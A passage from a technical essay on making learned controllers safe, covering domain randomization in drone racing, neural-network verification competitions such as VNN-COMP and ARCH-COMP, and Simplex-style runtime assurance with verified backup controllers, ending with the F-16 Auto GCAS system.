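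Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions and found that the faster ones were less reliable. To make the slower versions more cautious, they stopped rewarding progress above a certain speed and made the gates in the simulator smaller. The most reliable version took about 23 seconds to fly two laps and succeeded in 38 of its 43 flights. The version that won the time trial took about 17 seconds and succeeded in five of seven. Seven flights are too few for a precise comparison, and the researchers attribute most of the slower version's failures to hardware or development problems. Still, engineers evidently have to choose between speed and caution with learned controllers too.

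All of these versions learned in a simulator with equations for thrust, drag and rotation. The researchers estimated the constants in the equations from recorded flights. They also threw the drone spinning into the air without its propellers to measure how its weight was distributed. Reinforcement learning still needs an environment model, but in the training program, where the simulator produces the experience from which the controller learns. The controller itself doesn't need to solve the equations the way a model-based controller does.

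To prepare the network for errors in this model, the researchers used domain randomization, which means changing the simulator's constants at random for each practice flight. They varied 30 constants, most of them by up to 40% or 50% in either direction, so the network had to learn responses that work across the range instead of relying on exact values. During the fastest flight, the measured forces sometimes differed from the basic model's predictions by more than 30%, but the drone still completed the course.

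However, domain randomization offers much less than a proof that covers the same range. If θ stands for the simulator's constants, training tries to maximise

the average, over random choices of θ, of the total reward

A proof of safety has to hold for every θ in the range. Suppose the car from the earlier braking example travels at 15 m/s, reacts in half a second, and trains on roads where its braking is equally likely to be any value from 2 to 6 m/s². If it keeps 57.5 metres clear ahead, it stops in time whenever it can brake at 2.25 m/s² or more, as it can in about 94% of practice runs. Training may settle on this gap if the reward for the time saved outweighs the penalty for the remaining crashes. A verifier would reject it, because the car needs 63.75 metres when it can brake at only 2 m/s².

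Training cannot try every combination either. With 30 constants, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, ways to set each one to its highest or lowest value, and values in between add more. Someone still has to choose the range, so the modeller's dilemma applies to randomization too.

Randomization does not protect against what the simulator leaves out. In Bahnam and colleagues' tests, simulated lap times matched real ones closely, but simulated crash rates predicted real ones less well. The simulator did not accurately represent errors in the drone's estimate of its position, which sometimes caused real crashes. That omission matters more for safety than a small error in lap time.

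Two crashes of the version that won the time trial had a similar cause. Violent manoeuvres and vibration pushed the drone's acceleration sensor beyond its limit of 16 g, so it gave false readings. The researchers solved this with a hand-written rule that made the drone use the acceleration predicted by the equations when the sensor readings differed too much from it. The next three flights with this rule succeeded. In another event, with four drones on the track at once, their drone flew into a competitor because it could not detect other drones.

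Learning can make a controller tolerant, sometimes highly tolerant, of wrong values in an environment model. It does not remove the need for a model, and it cannot be relied on when the model lacks a variable that matters.

### Whether complexity requires learning

Some more general arguments for learning start from the complexity of the world and conclude that a successful controller must have certain features. Four are often relevant here, but they may show only that a controller must be complex, not that it must be learned.

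The oldest relevant result is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby used a table with a row for each disturbance that can affect a system, a column for each response a controller can make, and the outcome in each cell. He assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. With R responses, the same outcome can therefore occur for at most R disturbances, and a controller facing D disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. With twelve disturbances and three responses, for example, at least four outcomes remain possible, and the controller would need at least twelve responses to guarantee a single outcome.

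The law shows that a controller needs enough different responses, but a very simple rule can produce them. "Push back with a force equal to the disturbance" produces infinitely many. The assumption about the table also fails in many cases that matter for safety. Hard braking stops a car in front of a van, a fallen tree or a cow, so one response can deal with many disturbances. This gives some reason to hope that a simple controller can keep a car safe even if driving well takes a complex one.

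In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They defined a good regulator as one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and proved that the simplest good regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. The "model" is only this matching of states to responses, so the theorem is much weaker than the title, which suggests that a controller must contain something like a map of its environment.

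The matching that the theorem requires can exist without learning or much complexity. A thermostat that turns on the boiler below 20 degrees has it, although it cannot predict the temperature. A regulator that ignores the state also counts if one response works in every state. Predictable outcomes need not be good. A controller that always heats the room to 40 degrees would satisfy the definition.

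A more recent argument is the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their claim that an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, is often "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" in which it makes decisions. On this view, faster computers would not close the gap, because the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. The hypothesis is an empirical claim, not a theorem. If it is true, no agent can store a complete model of its environment, and every controller has to act on an approximation.

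An agent with limited memory may do better if it keeps replacing what it knows with whatever matters now. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes earlier work in which limits on an agent's capacity favour continual adaptation over a fixed solution. This comes closer than Ashby's arguments to a case for learning, but it applies to learning during use, and reinforcement learning in the racing experiments took place before the flights. Some adaptation also needs no neural network. For example, a car could estimate the road's grip by fitting one number in a short, hand-written formula to its measurements.

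Learning also does not remove an agent's own limits. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) analyses a decision-maker with limited memory as the number of possible states of the world grows. If its memory grows fast enough, the losses from this limit shrink towards zero. Otherwise, it ends up effectively ignoring almost all the states, however it updates its beliefs.

The main alternative that *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* discusses is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As models grow and have to solve more tasks, fewer functions can solve all of them, so the models may converge on an accurate description of reality. An agent trained in a simulator based on such a model should then work in the real world without further training. This would strengthen the case for learning considerably, because the environment model itself would be learned.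 The hypothesis is still unproven, and even if models do converge, someone would have to show that a particular model was accurate enough for a safety proof.

The fourth argument is a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always knows which state it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices for suitable goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

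|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals that cannot both be met. Suppose pushing a stuck door opens it with an unknown probability. The agent can aim for the door to open more than k times in n attempts, or for it to open k times or fewer. A competent agent will usually choose the more likely result. An observer can estimate how likely the door is to open by changing k and noting where the agent's choice switches.

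For an event with a probability of 0.5, the estimate from an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is wrong by at most about 0.11. The estimate improves as the agent succeeds more often or can handle longer goals. However, Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of agents that only pursue immediate results need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover a racing network that can pursue only one goal.

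Richens and colleagues' proof that a general agent has a model of its environment applies however the agent was made, although they say the agent "must have learned" the model. The theorem would also cover a planner and model that a programmer wrote by hand, if the planner performed well enough. General competence therefore requires information about the environment. Learning is at most another way to obtain the model, which undermines the hope that it lets a general agent do without one when engineers cannot write it.

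The assumptions are still far from the conditions on a city street, where a car cannot see everything and conditions change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that it also holds for agents competent at a smaller range of goals. Even so, the model need not be complete. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a useful model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

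The guarantee is particularly weak for rare events. If an action causes a crash with a probability of 0.001, the estimate from the same agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is only guaranteed to be within about 0.0067 of the true value, so it could be zero or more than seven times the true value. An agent can therefore come close to the best possible success rate on all its goals without containing a reliable estimate of how often its actions cause a crash.

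## Proving properties of a neural network

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula, and engineers can read every weight in it. A verifier can therefore analyze it like any other program. But usually nobody can explain why the weights work. The designers of a cache protocol can suggest an invariant because they know why the protocol works. Without that knowledge, a network's verifier has to rely on calculation.

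### Bounds and cases

Verifiers work best on networks made mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two such units. The output is their sum:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose Φ requires that y never exceed 1.5. Bound propagation tries to prove this by passing a range of values through the network. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove Φ because the calculation allows both units to output 1 at once. In fact, the first outputs 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

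The verifier can remove this error by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives x₁ − x₂, so y is between 0 and 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives x₂ − x₁, so y is again between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so y is always between 0 and 1, and Φ holds.

Better bounds sometimes make splitting unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

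y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the bounds are still written in terms of them, whereas a plain range does not record which inputs a value came from. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest between thirteen verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds of this kind with case splitting.

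### Why the cases multiply

A verifier has to split on a unit only if the bounds don't settle whether its total is positive. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n of them can require 2ⁿ cases. Ten undecided units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The actual number is often much smaller. In the example above, two undecided units would allow four combinations, but splitting on one also decides the other.

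In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete, even if the property consists only of simple linear inequalities. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast search method that works for every network probably doesn't exist, because it would also solve a large family of problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve.

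A logical formula made up of conditions on k true-or-false variables can be encoded as a network with one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable. The network adds up ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x) over all k inputs. This expression equals 1 if x is exactly 0 or 1, and is smaller otherwise. For a condition such as "A or B or not C", the network subtracts ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The output can then reach k only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition at once. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output reaches k could therefore also determine quickly whether any such formula can be satisfied.

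This result concerns the worst case. In practice, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the competition's problems came from ReluSplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to have more undecided units while computing the same outputs.

### Collision advice for aircraft

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the standard test case. Engineers had calculated the best advice for many encounters and stored it in large tables. To save memory, they trained 45 small networks to reproduce the tables. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs describe the encounter, including the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds. It outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

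Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires a sharp right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They proved many of the properties and found counterexamples to others. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. This makes 186 problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds.

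This is a favourable case for verification because each input is a physical quantity. An engineer can therefore write Φ in terms of distances and angles, which isn't possible for a pedestrian detector.

### What verifiers can now handle

The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The table shows how much these networks vary in size and how the questions change for larger networks.

| Task | Weights | Inputs | What the verifier has to prove |
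|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | A measure of distance from the target keeps falling |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right throughout a range of encounters |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same after small changes to between one and all of the pixel values |

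The properties proved for the smallest networks cover whole ranges of physical situations, while those proved for the largest cover only small changes to individual photographs. This second kind of property, called local robustness, doesn't require the network to label images correctly in general. The two vision transformers in the table label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so a proof that small changes don't affect their answers is of limited use.

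The traffic-sign problems show the same gap. One network recognised 96% of German signs but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese signs, even though the test used only types of sign that also exist in Germany. The verification problems covered small pixel changes to three German test images per network, so a perfect score on them would not have revealed the weakness on foreign signs.

The proportion of problems a tool solves is also hard to interpret, because the people who propose problems often remove the easy ones. For the vision transformers, they left out images that an older method could verify and images for which a standard attack found a counterexample.

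Verifiers can have bugs too, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards ten for a correct one. Some problems contain counterexamples hidden to catch tools that report proofs too readily. An AI coding assistant wrote most of Vibecheck, the second-place tool, which makes such checks more important. Many proofs also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, so an input very close to the limit may satisfy the property on one machine and violate it on another. These proofs, like seL4's, depend on an assumption about the hardware.

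### From a single answer to a whole run

To verify a closed loop, engineers connect the network to equations for the plant, their term for the machine or process that the controller steers. The verifier then computes a reachable set in steps:

1. It starts from all the states in which a run may begin.
2. It bounds the actions that the network can choose in those states.
3. It uses the equations to bound the states that these actions can lead to before the next decision, and repeats the procedure from there.

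If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, every run in the model is safe for that length of time. But each step adds some error, which enlarges the set that the next step starts from.

Suppose a cart is at position x, and at each step the controller moves it towards zero by u = x/2. If the cart starts between −1 and 1, it will be within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A verifier that tracks only ranges records that x is between −1 and 1 and u is between −0.5 and 0.5. It treats the two as independent, so it calculates that the new position, x − u, could be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. This range grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it runs from about −58 to 58. The controller is safe, but the verifier cannot prove it. Better tools track how u depends on x, but for real networks and nonlinear dynamics they can do so only approximately.

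In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) tried four tools on twelve such systems. The plants had between two and twelve state variables, and no network had more than a thousand units. One tool, CORA, attempted 23 problems. It proved the property in 14, found a real violation in seven, and left two unresolved. For one of the 14, balancing a pole on a cart, it succeeded only after the researchers shrank the range of starting states to 40% of its original width in each dimension. The tools' verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025.

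Network size alone doesn't explain which problems were hardest. CORA took eight seconds to verify a controller with 500 units for a simple model of a car, but no tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem whose controller has 512 units. Simulated docking runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew until it was useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other craft. They think most tools failed on the pole-balancing problem because its controller makes decisions at a high frequency, 50 times a second for ten seconds. For a quadrotor drone with twelve state variables, CORA proved in 33 seconds that the controller brings the drone to the right height and keeps it there. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, needed almost an hour and had to split the starting states into 1,024 parts.

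The way engineers train a network also affects how long it takes to verify. Researchers trained two controllers for a simple robot, both with two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained the first on single states, as is usual, and the second on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and about two seconds to verify the second.

The competition also included VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. In one problem, the pilot's aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another about 130 feet below, and the networks must keep the two more than 100 feet apart in height for the next ten seconds. Both CORA and CROWN-Reach prove that the system is safe if the pilot always responds with the middle one of the allowed accelerations, but find a violation if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The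 networks and the property are the same in both versions, so the difference in results comes entirely from the model of the pilot.

### Certificates instead of step-by-step computation

Engineers can avoid accumulating errors by finding a quantity that falls at every step. In the cart example, x² works. After one step the position is x/2, so the new value is x²/4, which is smaller unless x is already zero. This check covers runs of any length, because the cart can never get further from zero than where it started. A quantity that is zero at the target, and positive and falling everywhere else, is called a Lyapunov function. A barrier function is a related certificate for safety. It is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero in every starting state, and no run can take it from zero or above to below zero.

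For complicated systems, nobody can guess such a function, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as one. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A learner proposes a controller and a certificate, and a verifier looks for states in which the certificate's conditions fail. The learner adds any such states to its training data and tries again, until the verifier finds none or time runs out. The guarantee depends only on the final check, so nobody has to trust the learner.

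The check still has to cover the whole region in which the certificate should hold, and this region grows quickly with the number of state variables. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple method that checks points on a grid. With 100 points along each axis, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, one with six needs 10¹², and one with twelve needs 10²⁴. Practical verifiers do better than a plain grid, but the certificate problems in the 2026 competition had at most six state variables.

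In the drone problem from the table above, the proof also depends on a simplified model of the drone. The researchers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that the verifier would only have to handle ReLUs. A proof about this system applies to the real drone only if someone separately bounds the difference between the network and the equations, and the difference between the equations and the real drone.

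Some researchers settle for a statistical guarantee. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) compute sets of states from which a vehicle can still reach its goal safely, then train a network to steer through them. They assess the trained network with conformal prediction, which uses the results of sample runs to bound how often similar runs will fail. This scales more easily than a proof, but the bound applies only if future conditions resemble those in the sample.

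### Repairing a controller that fails

When a verifier finds a violation, engineers can retrain the network, but this may introduce new faults elsewhere. Forbidding only the last action before an accident is also not enough, because a car that is already too close to an obstacle will hit it even if it brakes. The controller has to act differently several steps earlier.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents a method that uses a failed proof to find where to repair a controller. The controller divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and chooses one fixed action for each cell. When the reachable set touches an unsafe state, the program looks for a different action at the last decision. If no action works there, it goes back one decision and looks for actions that keep the system safe for two steps, and so on. It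 then selects one action per cell so that all the repairs work together and the controller changes as little as possible, and resumes the proof from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The researchers tested this on three tasks. For a car that follows another car, the program repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for an unlimited time. When given only the definition of a crash, it took about 19 seconds per controller. The controllers' average driving score also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. The comparison method, which trained ordinary networks for another 200,000 steps, produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

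In a version of the docking task, the program certified all three controllers up to the point of docking, and changed fewer than one cell in 100,000 in the controller that had behaved worst. In the third task, a car had completed 1,000 simulated runs without an accident, but the verifier could not rule out a collision after three decisions. The program changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the suspected collision may have been a false alarm.

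These results are good evidence that learned components can be verified. However, the researchers chose a type of controller that suits the verifier. Training produces a circuit of small lookup tables instead of the usual weighted sums, so the verifier can determine the exact action in each cell instead of bounding it. The tasks also had few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

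The model of the road is even more restrictive. In the car-following task, the car in front always drives at a constant speed. The proof covers unlimited time, but it does not apply once the driver in front brakes. In Sasaki and colleagues' version of the task, the car in front brakes, but with one fixed command, and the proof covers five seconds.

### What stands in for every possible image

If a controller steers by camera, the verifier must also bound the images that the camera could deliver in each state. Allowing every pixel to change slightly doesn't cover these images, because moving a white line on a black background sideways by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white. A bound on pixel changes wide enough to include this shift would admit every possible image, including images without a line.

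TaxiNet, a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, became the main test case for a different approach. In 2022 Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a second network to generate the camera's view from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The other two, called latent variables, stand for everything else that varied between the training images. The researchers then joined the generator to the controller to make a single network that takes the four numbers and returns a steering command, so a verifier can treat it much like ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues' competition included problems based on this network, in which each latent variable ranges from −0.8 to 0.8. The competition also included problems about a car's view of the vehicle ahead, with one number for the distance and four for the rest of the scene.

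In these proofs, "all possible images" means every image the generator produces from the permitted numbers. If none of the training images showed snow or a fuel truck on the taxiway, the generator is unlikely to produce an image with either. Even in familiar conditions, a real photograph may differ from every generated image. Estornell, Jung and Everett point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) that such methods may therefore fail to give a true over-approximation, meaning a set that includes every image the camera could take. Without one, a proof that every generated image leads to a safe action does not extend to the real camera.

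Estornell and colleagues use geometry instead of a generator. They divide a scene into objects and describe how each one moves when the state changes. One of their tasks uses a pendulum with two arms, where the first arm's angle determines how its image rotates and where the second arm is attached. For example, if the first angle is between 45 and 50 degrees and the second is between 10 and 13, the method calculates upper and lower bounds for each pixel. It then carries these bounds through the controller and the equations of motion.

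This gave useful reachable sets for several steps in three simulated tasks, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 input values. Bounding the largest images took between 4 and 26 seconds per step. The sets became looser with every step, most noticeably for the second arm of the pendulum.

The bounds are sound because a simulator draws its images by placing known shapes on a known background. The method needs equations for the plant, a list of the objects and a rule for how each one moves. Nobody can supply that list for a city street. In their experiments, Estornell and colleagues considered only movement, not changes in brightness. They say that using the method in the real world would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

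### Network size or environment model

A verifier that could instantly answer any question about any network and its plant would settle the docking and pole-balancing problems and let engineers verify much larger controllers. But the verdict on VerticalCAS would still depend on how the pilot responds, the car-following proof would still depend on the driver in front, and the TaxiNet proof would still cover only generated images.

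Network size is already a smaller obstacle to verifying controllers than it seems. The network that won the drone race in Abu Dhabi has fewer weights than a single ACAS Xu network. But it makes 500 decisions a second, ten times as many as the pole-balancing controller that most tools could not verify. In closed settings, the number of steps, the number of state variables and the form of the safety rule often matter more than network size. Engineers can use certificates to avoid errors that build up from step to step, or train controllers that are easier to verify.

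Size also seriously limits the verification of perception, since the largest image networks have only been checked against small changes to particular pictures. But a faster verifier would still need the missing specification and a sound model of what the camera might see. The environment model is therefore the binding constraint in open-ended environments, and would be even if the controller were a short handwritten program.

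## Switching to a verified backup controller

An engineer who cannot verify a neural network can still try to build a system that stays safe whatever the network does. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed. It has three parts:

- The main controller does the ordinary work. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
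- The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and its only task is to keep the system safe.
- The decision module checks the actions that the main controller proposes and determines which controller acts.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compare a system with a verified backup controller to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. The student can drive as long as the instructor can step in.

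The difficulty is switching to the backup controller early enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent a crash. The decision module therefore needs the recoverable set, the states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. This set depends on the backup, so a car whose backup can steer as well as brake may be able to recover from more states than one whose backup can only brake.

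### The switching rule and its proof

Let R be the recoverable set, x the current state and a the action that the main controller proposes. Let β(x) be the action the backup would choose, and f(x, a) the state that follows if the system takes action a. R must meet two conditions:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If x is in R, then f(x, β(x)) is also in R.

The decision module follows one rule. If f(x, a) is in R, it carries out a, and otherwise it carries out β(x).

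Suppose the system starts in R. If the decision module accepts a, the next state is in R, because the module checks this before accepting. If it rejects a, the backup acts, and the next state is in R by the second condition. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system never leaves R and never reaches an unsafe state.

The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller chose a, so it holds even if the network is badly trained, broken or malicious, much as seL4's proof allows any behaviour from user programs. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can also replace the main controller without repeating the verification.

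However, the proof uses f, which includes the environment. If several next states are possible, all of them must be in R. The decision module must also know the current state and finish its check in time.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, R contains every state in which the gap is at least the braking distance v²/(2b). At 15 m/s, with brakes that slow the car by 6 m/s² and no reaction delay, that distance is 18.75 metres. But if the decision module acts only every 0.1 seconds, it cannot wait until the gap is that small. In the worst case, the main controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check:

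| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the next check | 15 + 3 × 0.1 | 15.3 m/s |
| Distance covered by then | 15 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² | 1.515 m |
| Braking distance from the new speed | 15.3² / (2 × 6) | 19.51 m |
| Gap needed now | 1.515 + 19.51 | 21.02 m |

The backup must therefore take over when the gap falls to about 21.0 metres. With half a second between checks, it would have to take over at about 30.6 metres.

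A less cautious decision module can check the specific action the main controller proposes. If that action is just to hold speed at 15 m/s, the main controller can stay in charge until the gap is 20.25 metres. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes both approaches. Checking the proposed action gives the main controller more freedom, but requires the decision module to predict the action's effect at every step.

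### Giving control back

In the original architecture, the main controller stayed off after a handover until a person turned it on again. That is safe, but a robot whose backup controller brakes would stop at the first difficulty and never finish its task.

Phan and colleagues' version, Neural Simplex, returns control automatically. In one simulated test, a small rover with 32 distance sensors crossed a field of obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needed 0.2 metres to stop, and it had to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. The researchers added a centimetre because an obstacle might stick out between two sensors' lines of sight. At top speed, the backup therefore took over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The main controller regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which prevented rapid switching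 back and forth. Returning control doesn't weaken the proof, because the main controller's actions still have to pass the same check.

Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the backup is in control. The network continues to propose actions, and a simulator predicts what each would have done. In the rover test, an action that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set received a penalty of 20,000 points. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the original and retrained networks on their own from 1,000 starting positions. Retraining cut the number of runs that triggered the switching rule from 100 to eight and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970.

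Another test used a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its backup can only turn off the insulin pump. It cannot remove insulin that the patient has already received, so the decision module has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. The researchers deliberately stopped the network's training early. The backup had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs, but in none of the remaining 9,600.

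These improvements are not proofs about the networks. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, and the patient was simulated with a simple set of equations. The backup therefore has to stay in place however well the retrained network performs.

How engineers use the backup during training also affects whether a network learns to act safely. Phan and colleagues trained some networks to balance a pole by replacing every unsafe action with the backup's action and learning only from the replacement. When tested alone, these networks proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. Networks that were penalized for their own unsafe actions never did. If a backup replaces a network's unsafe actions during training, the network may thus never learn to avoid situations that require the backup.

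### How much performance the backup costs

Hobbs and colleagues say that this kind of design lets engineers avoid the usual trade-off between performance and safety. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, where they simulated a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of a planned path. They used two learned controllers, one fully trained and one whose training they cut short to make it unsafe. The backup was a simple steering rule limited to 0.5 m/s. The table shows the results on a track with square corners.

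| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, fully trained | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Learned, training cut short | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Simplex with the fully trained controller | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Simplex with the undertrained controller | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Conventional controller (regulated pure pursuit) | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

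The Simplex versions kept the robot within the limit, which neither learned controller did alone. But they were hardly faster than the backup alone. The conventional controller also stayed within the limit and was almost twice as fast, so an operator would have gained nothing from the learned component in this test.

One reason is that the backup, once in control, kept it for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed in the researchers' calculations to bring the robot back to the path. The researchers had also estimated the recoverable set cautiously. Jäger and colleagues conclude that performance can improve only within the limits of what the backup can make safe. A better backup may therefore improve performance more than a better network.

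The estimate of the recoverable set, which came from about 1.2 million simulated runs on random paths, was also wrong. In the runs that began inside the estimated set, the backup never let the robot stray more than 0.681 metres. On the square track, the robot strayed 0.936 metres, because the random paths had not covered such sharp corners. This was still within the one-metre limit, but only because the limit left some room for error. The switching proof requires a true recoverable set, which a large number of simulations does not guarantee.

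### Checking each plan instead of the backup

Computing a recoverable set in advance can be impractical for a system with many variables. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by checking individual plans during operation. Neither controller has to be verified. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes one command.
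2. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that starts with it.
3. The decision module uses a model to predict the result. It accepts the sequence only if the system stays safe throughout, and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever.
4. If the decision module accepts the sequence, it stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise it carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

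The system must start with a safe plan. It then always has one, because the decision module replaces a stored plan only with another that has passed the check. A faulty backup can make the system overcautious but not unsafe.

In one simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle at the same time. The decision module rejected their proposed plans ten times, and all the robots reached their targets. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7.

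Another simulation used F-16 fighter aircraft. For the backup, the researchers adapted neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that was designed for pairs of aircraft and is a standard test for verifiers. When three aircraft flew towards the same point and followed the networks directly, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the closest pass was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own, but they turned the aircraft so far off course that the closest pass was 5,342 feet. With the decision module, the aircraft flew much straighter, and the closest pass was 1,600 feet.

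With fifteen aircraft, the closest pass was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot more than the minimum separation. That margin is enough only if the model is almost perfect. The method also needs a lot of computation during flight. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, a single processor simulating all fifteen in turn could predict only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. If a check took too long, the stored plan would keep the aircraft safe, but they would make less progress.

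### A backup for fighter pilots

The strongest evidence from real use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, where the main controller is a human pilot. AFRL, the U.S. Air Force's research laboratory, developed it with the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and it entered service on that aircraft in 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. AFRL reports that ground collisions have accounted for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths.

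The system uses GPS to locate the aircraft and compares its projected path with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and then pulls up. In Simplex terms, the recoverable set contains the states from which this manoeuvre still clears the terrain.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

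Fighter pilots also fly low and dive on purpose, so a system that took over early would often interrupt them when nothing was wrong. AFRL's design limits these nuisance activations by waiting until the last instant to take over. According to Defence Blog, a military news site, pilots can override it. The override makes the system more acceptable to them, but it gives up part of the Simplex guarantee, which has to hold whatever the main controller does.

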